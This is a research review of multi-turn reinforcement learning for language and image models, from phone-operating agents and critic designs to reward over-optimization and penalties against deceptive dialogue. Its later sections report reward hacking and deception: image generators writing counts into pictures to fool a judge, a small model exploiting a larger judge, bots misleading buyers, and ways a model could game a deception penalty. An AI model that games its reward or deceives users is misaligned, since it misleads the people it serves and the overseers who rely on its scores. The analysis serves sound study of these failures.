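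### Phones, clarifying questions and plans

Levine and his co-authors later tried several simpler kinds of critic. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones from screenshots. It learned first from recorded attempts and then from its own practice, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judging whether it had completed each task. Its value functions learned directly from success or failure, without Bellman backups. The model then learned to imitate only actions with a high enough estimated advantage, and training favored successes on tasks it usually failed.

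DigiRL raised success on held-out web shopping tasks from 17.7%, the rate for a model trained on human demonstrations, to 67.2%. (The paper's conclusion gives 68.2%, the figure for the training tasks.) Practice accounted for more of this gain than the value functions did. Filtered behavioral cloning, which learns no value function, reached 57.8% with the same combination of recorded attempts and practice, a gain of about 40 of the 49.5 points. When both methods used only recorded attempts, they tied at 45.8%. On a second set of more general tasks, DigiRL led even with only recorded attempts, by 62.8% to 50.7%.

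Bai and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. Practice most consistently improved their ability to recover from mistakes, such as ending up on the wrong search page. Human demonstrations rarely show how to recover, while an agent that practices gets into such situations constantly. Over a few days in June 2024, a frozen copy of the agent got gradually worse as websites changed, while a copy that continued training did not. This is a serious limitation for Levine's plan to learn mainly from archives, at least where the environment changes quickly.

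*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returned to one of Levine's first examples, the clarifying question. In its benchmark, ColBench, an agent writes a Python function or designs a web page for a simulated person, starting from a vague description. It has up to ten rounds to find out what the person wants. During training, the critic is given the reference solution, which the agent can't see. If the agent asks how to handle an empty list, the critic can use the solution to check whether the answer matters for the finished program, instead of inferring this from many successes and failures.

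SWEET-RL also changes the form of the critic. ILQL and ArCHer add a new output to a language model and train it to produce a number. Zhou and colleagues found that this generalizes poorly from limited data, probably because the task is so different from predicting text. SWEET-RL's critic instead expresses an action's advantage as the average log probability that a language model gives the action's tokens. It learns by comparing whole conversations, so that the better one gets the higher total advantage. SWEET-RL raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it matched or beat GPT-4o. The result is good evidence that offline training can teach a model to ask useful clarifying questions, but the method needs a correct answer to show the critic, which a company with an archive of failed support chats may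 not have.

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network, using a version of IQL, to predict how likely a given plan is to lead to various outcomes. In their example, an agent trying to persuade someone considers stressing an organization's credibility. The network estimates a 40% chance that the listener will be reassured and a 30% chance that they will find the message too vague to trust. The language model uses these estimates to revise its plan before writing.

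Here the action is a strategy, a third option besides a token or a message. The method also works with models available only through an API, such as GPT-4. On web navigation, social deduction games and persuasion, Hong and colleagues report better results than both multi-turn reinforcement learning and prompting methods that simulate possible futures. *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, a December 2025 paper that Levine also co-authored, returns to training the model itself, using a critic that writes its evaluations as text.

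### Are critics still worth training?

Some of the main alternatives have no learned critic. One is REINFORCE, an old method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Another is GRPO, which has a model attempt the same task several times and rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. (PPO normally does train a critic, as it did in LMRL-Gym.)

GRPO suits single answers better than conversations. Five support chats may all begin with the same complaint, but by the third turn one customer is calm and another has left, so the group's average result is no longer a fair baseline for judging the third message. In *GEM*, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore use a version of REINFORCE that compares the rewards following each turn with those across a whole batch of training data. Unlike GRPO, it can handle rewards at every turn and any value of the discount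 factor γ. A γ below 1 favors faster solutions. With γ = 0.9, solving a task on the second turn is worth 0.9, while solving it on the tenth is worth 0.39.

Liu and colleagues report results for this method in 24 environments, including games, coding, math with Python and answering questions with a search engine. Multi-turn training clearly no longer requires a learned critic, but these results don't establish that critics are inferior, particularly where data is hard to collect. All of these environments are programs, so an agent can practice in them as much as the developer's budget allows. The strongest argument for ArCHer's critic is that it reuses old conversations, which matters most when each new conversation takes up a real person's time. Neither side has tested its methods under that condition.

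There may also be ways to assign credit without training a separate critic. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to review a finished attempt. It estimates each action's advantage from how the model's probability for that action changes when only the text in its prompt is updated. If the model is less likely to tell the angry customer to restart the computer after reading how the chat ended, that instruction was probably a mistake. The estimate's accuracy is limited by how well the model can identify why the customer left.

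## Rewards pushed too far: image generators and deceptive dialogue

Levine's group has also applied multi-step reinforcement learning to image generators. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which Levine co-authored, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO is useful for studying what happens when training pushes a reward too far, because the damage is visible in the images.

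### Denoising as a series of actions

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time, over 50 steps in DDPO's experiments, until it reaches a finished image, x₀. During the model's original training, developers add noise to real images, and a network learns to predict cleaner versions. At each step of generation, the network predicts an average, μ, for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the model draws that image at random from a bell curve of fixed width σ around μ.

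Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image xₜ, and the action is the next image, xₜ₋₁. The reward is 0 until the last step, when the finished image gets the score r(x₀, c). A support chat has the same structure if the only reward comes when the screen works.

Nobody can compute the exact probability that the model will produce a particular finished image, because that would mean adding up every sequence of noisy images that could lead to it. The probability of a single step is easy, since it is just the height of a bell curve. Training can therefore estimate the policy gradient, the change to the network that raises expected reward fastest, without approximating any probabilities. The gradient is the average of

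r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. Apart from a constant, log p is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖²/2σ², so making a step more likely means moving μ toward the image the model happened to draw. In practice, DDPO compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, so steps that led to a better-than-average image become more likely and the others less likely. It has no critic, and all 50 steps get the same credit.

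Earlier work used reward-weighted training instead. The model generates images, and developers train it on them with the ordinary denoising objective, giving more weight to those that scored well. Keeping only the best tenth, weighted equally, is filtered behavioral cloning on the model's own output. In theory, weighting the log probability of each finished image by exp(βr) approximately maximizes reward while keeping the policy near its starting point. But ordinary denoising training optimizes only a bound on that log probability, so diffusion models introduce a second approximation.

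### From file sizes to dolphins on bikes

The two simplest rewards were for making an image's JPEG file as small or as large as possible. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't control it through a prompt. A third reward was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. On all three, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images. DDPO also updated the model after every 256 images instead of every 10,000. Updating more often improved reward-weighted training up to a point, but its rewards stayed below DDPO's.

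The fourth reward used LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, to answer the question "what is happening in this image?" and automatically scored how similar the answer was to the prompt. Each prompt combined one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model never succeeded with a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce. The model improved on it because training also included the other prompts.

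The effects of training also extended to new animals, everyday objects and new activities such as taking an exam. When Black and colleagues measured this for the aesthetic reward, the gains carried over very well to 38 new animals and less well to objects.

After the image generator was trained to match its prompts, nearly all its images became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened because pretraining data mostly shows the kinds of scenes in the prompts as drawings, or because LLaVA, the model that scored the images, recognizes simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was already adapting to LLaVA in a way that users might not want.

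### When the score rises and the image gets worse

Reward over-optimization, or *reward hacking*, means raising the measured reward so far that the result no longer serves its purpose. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the range in which increasing the training reward strictly decreases the true reward. The ILQL agents that collected upvotes with near-identical, probably toxic comments were an example in text. Black and colleagues give three examples in images.

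When they rewarded large files, the model eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. The reward was accurate, since noise is hard to compress, but it didn't require an animal to be visible. When they asked for a particular number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This reward was wrong, because LLaVA based its count on the text.

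In the third, less obvious example, the researchers used the prompt "four wolves in the park", trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and tracked the aesthetic score separately. The aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries, a decline they considered neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The images were still good at 20,000 queries.

Black and colleagues left over-optimization for future work, calling it an important area to study. For their sample images, they hand-picked the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. The samples therefore show what DDPO can do when a person chooses the stopping point.

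### Penalties or early stopping

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. Training maximizes the reward minus β times this divergence, so a change has to earn enough reward to be worth making. (The imitation loss that rescued ArCHer's offline agent had a similar purpose.)

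For a single denoising step of fixed width σ, the divergence is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by 2σ². Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), who developed *DPOK* at the same time as DDPO, prove that the sum of these divergences over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence for the finished image, and they use that sum as their penalty. They argue that a model trained only on a learned reward may lose some of its original skill, and report that the penalty helps prevent a decline in image quality.

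Black and colleagues left the penalty out because of evidence from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the size of the penalty. The penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

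DDPO also beat DPOK's published scores on all four of DPOK's test prompts without using a penalty. But the two methods had different settings, and the scores were compared at 20,000 reward queries, when DDPO's images were still good. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method better preserves image quality under longer training.

Better evidence came from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, who trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. They compared versions with and without a KL penalty on prompts that specify objects, counts, colors and positions:

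| Model | Prompt accuracy | Image quality (DeQA) | Human preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with a penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both trained versions reached the same accuracy, but only the one with a penalty kept its image quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, though it makes training take longer. When they used a model of human preferences as the reward, image quality stayed high without a penalty, but different random starting points led to almost the same picture.

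They also used a reward that should prevent the turtle trick. An object detector counts the objects, and the reward is 1 minus the counting error divided by the requested number. An image with eight turtles instead of six gets 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67, and writing "six" above them should not raise the reward. Counting accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.95. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48 accuracy.

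A KL penalty still leaves open how far the model should be allowed to move. Aouad and colleagues give an answer for language models whose reward comes from human comparisons. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The limit on divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the limit can double, but this yields only about 41% more improvement. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and much smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its judgments. The formula fit the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

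### Image models in 2026

Since DDPO, researchers have tried to make the safeguards and the rewards more precise. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) said there was still little statistical evidence for early stopping or KL penalties. They used a critic to estimate a reward for each denoising step, and periodically reset the critic's most active neurons, which seemed to overfit to early training. To detect over-optimization, they checked whether gains on one reward carried over to others, a systematic version of the test that exposed the four-wolves problem.

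*GARDO* (2025) reports that applying a KL penalty to only the most uncertain 10% or so of images is enough to prevent reward hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adapts the penalty during training, which reduced blank white backgrounds while keeping rewards high.

These methods reduce the problem, but reward models still miss serious errors. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on a human-preference score, an object detector, a vision-language judge, and a combination of the first two. Every version produced physical impossibilities such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of images in which one image had such errors. The aesthetic score that DDPO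 had used rated the better image higher only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

Their own reward model, which they built from about 200 example images, was right 80% of the time. Adding it to the human-preference reward raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Developers may therefore have to choose whether realism or aesthetics matters more.

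A reward model can also become less useful as training changes the images it judges. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that as images grew more alike during training, the spread of an existing model's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, so the scores distinguished good images from bad less clearly. The new reward model accounts for the stage of training, and its spread rose from 1.23 to 2.67. It was trained partly to increase that spread, so the increase doesn't prove that its judgments are right. Stronger evidence is its 86.7% agreement with human preferences on an established test, 9.8 percentage points higher than its predecessor's.

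### Bots that persuade and deceive

A reward can also measure exactly what the developer wants and still leave the person in the conversation worse off. For example, a bot rewarded whenever a buyer agrees to view a house can earn that reward by lying about the backyard.

In his essay, Levine warns that the patterns in human behavior that help a tutor raise grades could also help a bot deceive people in advertising, sales or disinformation. He expected reinforcement learning to make bots significantly better at this than text prediction does. He saw the risk even in tech support, where training might improve "at least the customer's belief that their issue has been resolved". If the reward comes from customers clicking "solved", a bot may get as much reward for convincing them that the problem is fixed as for fixing it. Levine doesn't think such influence is always bad, and gives the example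 of a tutor who makes a lesson seem more interesting than it is.

He suggested developing "dialogue bot forensics" to detect manipulation. It might build on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent seems to be pursuing from its behavior. Analyzing many conversations this way could reveal that a supposedly neutral shopping assistant was steering people toward one brand. Levine called the field somewhat hypothetical but important.

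### Measuring deception and penalizing it

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, including Levine, measured how much a speaker misleads a listener and then trained a model to do it less. Their method requires knowing the facts, which someone investigating an unfamiliar bot often doesn't know.

One language model talks to another, and a language model also evaluates the conversation. Three of the five measures ask about each message: whether it is deceptive, how deceptive it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether it is false. A fourth, deceptive regret, adds up all changes in the listener's beliefs, including changes toward the truth. The new measure, *belief misalignment*, is

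(‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n,

where φ is the list of true facts, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. When every fact is a yes-or-no matter, this is the number of false beliefs added per message. In one of the paper's examples, an honest seller corrects both of a buyer's false beliefs in three messages and scores (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. Deceptive regret gives the same seller a high score because the buyer's beliefs changed so much.

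Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the other measures.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, on four tasks: persuading someone to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for a charity, and bargaining over objects. About 26% of the speakers' messages were deceptive even without instructions to deceive. Versions tuned to follow instructions were not reliably more honest. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, tuning raised belief misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task.

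They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the house task. They describe adding a penalty for deception to PPO's reward for success at the task, although the name of the best version, "PPO-min-deception", suggests that it may have learned from the penalty alone. The main results were:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
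| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage is hard to interpret because the raw scores can be negative, and they rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.49 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that buyers ended up worse informed than when they started.

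PPO's average task reward fell by about a quarter, though they also say that it did not significantly sacrifice task performance. Some loss is reasonable, since an honest seller can't attract buyers who would come only because of a lie. But supervised training on filtered dialogues achieved more than 60% of PPO's reduction in deception with almost no loss of task reward. Simpler methods were also strong competitors in several of the group's earlier experiments.

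### Could a model game the deception penalty?

A model could reduce its penalty under this formula by adding harmless messages. A seller who creates two false beliefs scores 0.5 over four messages but only 0.2 over ten. The penalty also covers only the listed facts, five in the house task, so a seller could mislead the buyer about an unlisted one, such as a leaking roof, without being penalized. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

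The estimates of what the listener believes can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a charity worker avoids mentioning the charity's weaknesses, and the conversation gets a belief misalignment score of 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to false beliefs that the omissions gave the donor, such as that the charity has already helped 100 children. But according to their list, the donor believed that before the conversation started. The score comes entirely from two changes in the final estimate. The donor supposedly stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the worker has discussed throughout, and starts believing that the charity has high administrative costs. Training against such estimates could reward a model for influencing the estimator's mistakes rather than for honesty.

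The main results don't show whether this happened, because they use the same measure the model was trained to reduce. The measure's correlation with human ratings doesn't show this either, since a measure that agrees with people on ordinary dialogues can stop agreeing with them once a model is trained to reduce it.

There is evidence that language models can game judges of this kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that, when trained without any safeguard, exploited a judge three times its size. A judge can therefore be gamed even when it is larger than the model it grades.

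A fairer test of the deception penalty would have people rate the trained model's conversations and would also score them with the four measures that training didn't use. If belief misalignment kept falling while those ratings got worse, the penalty would have the same problem as the reward for the four wolves.
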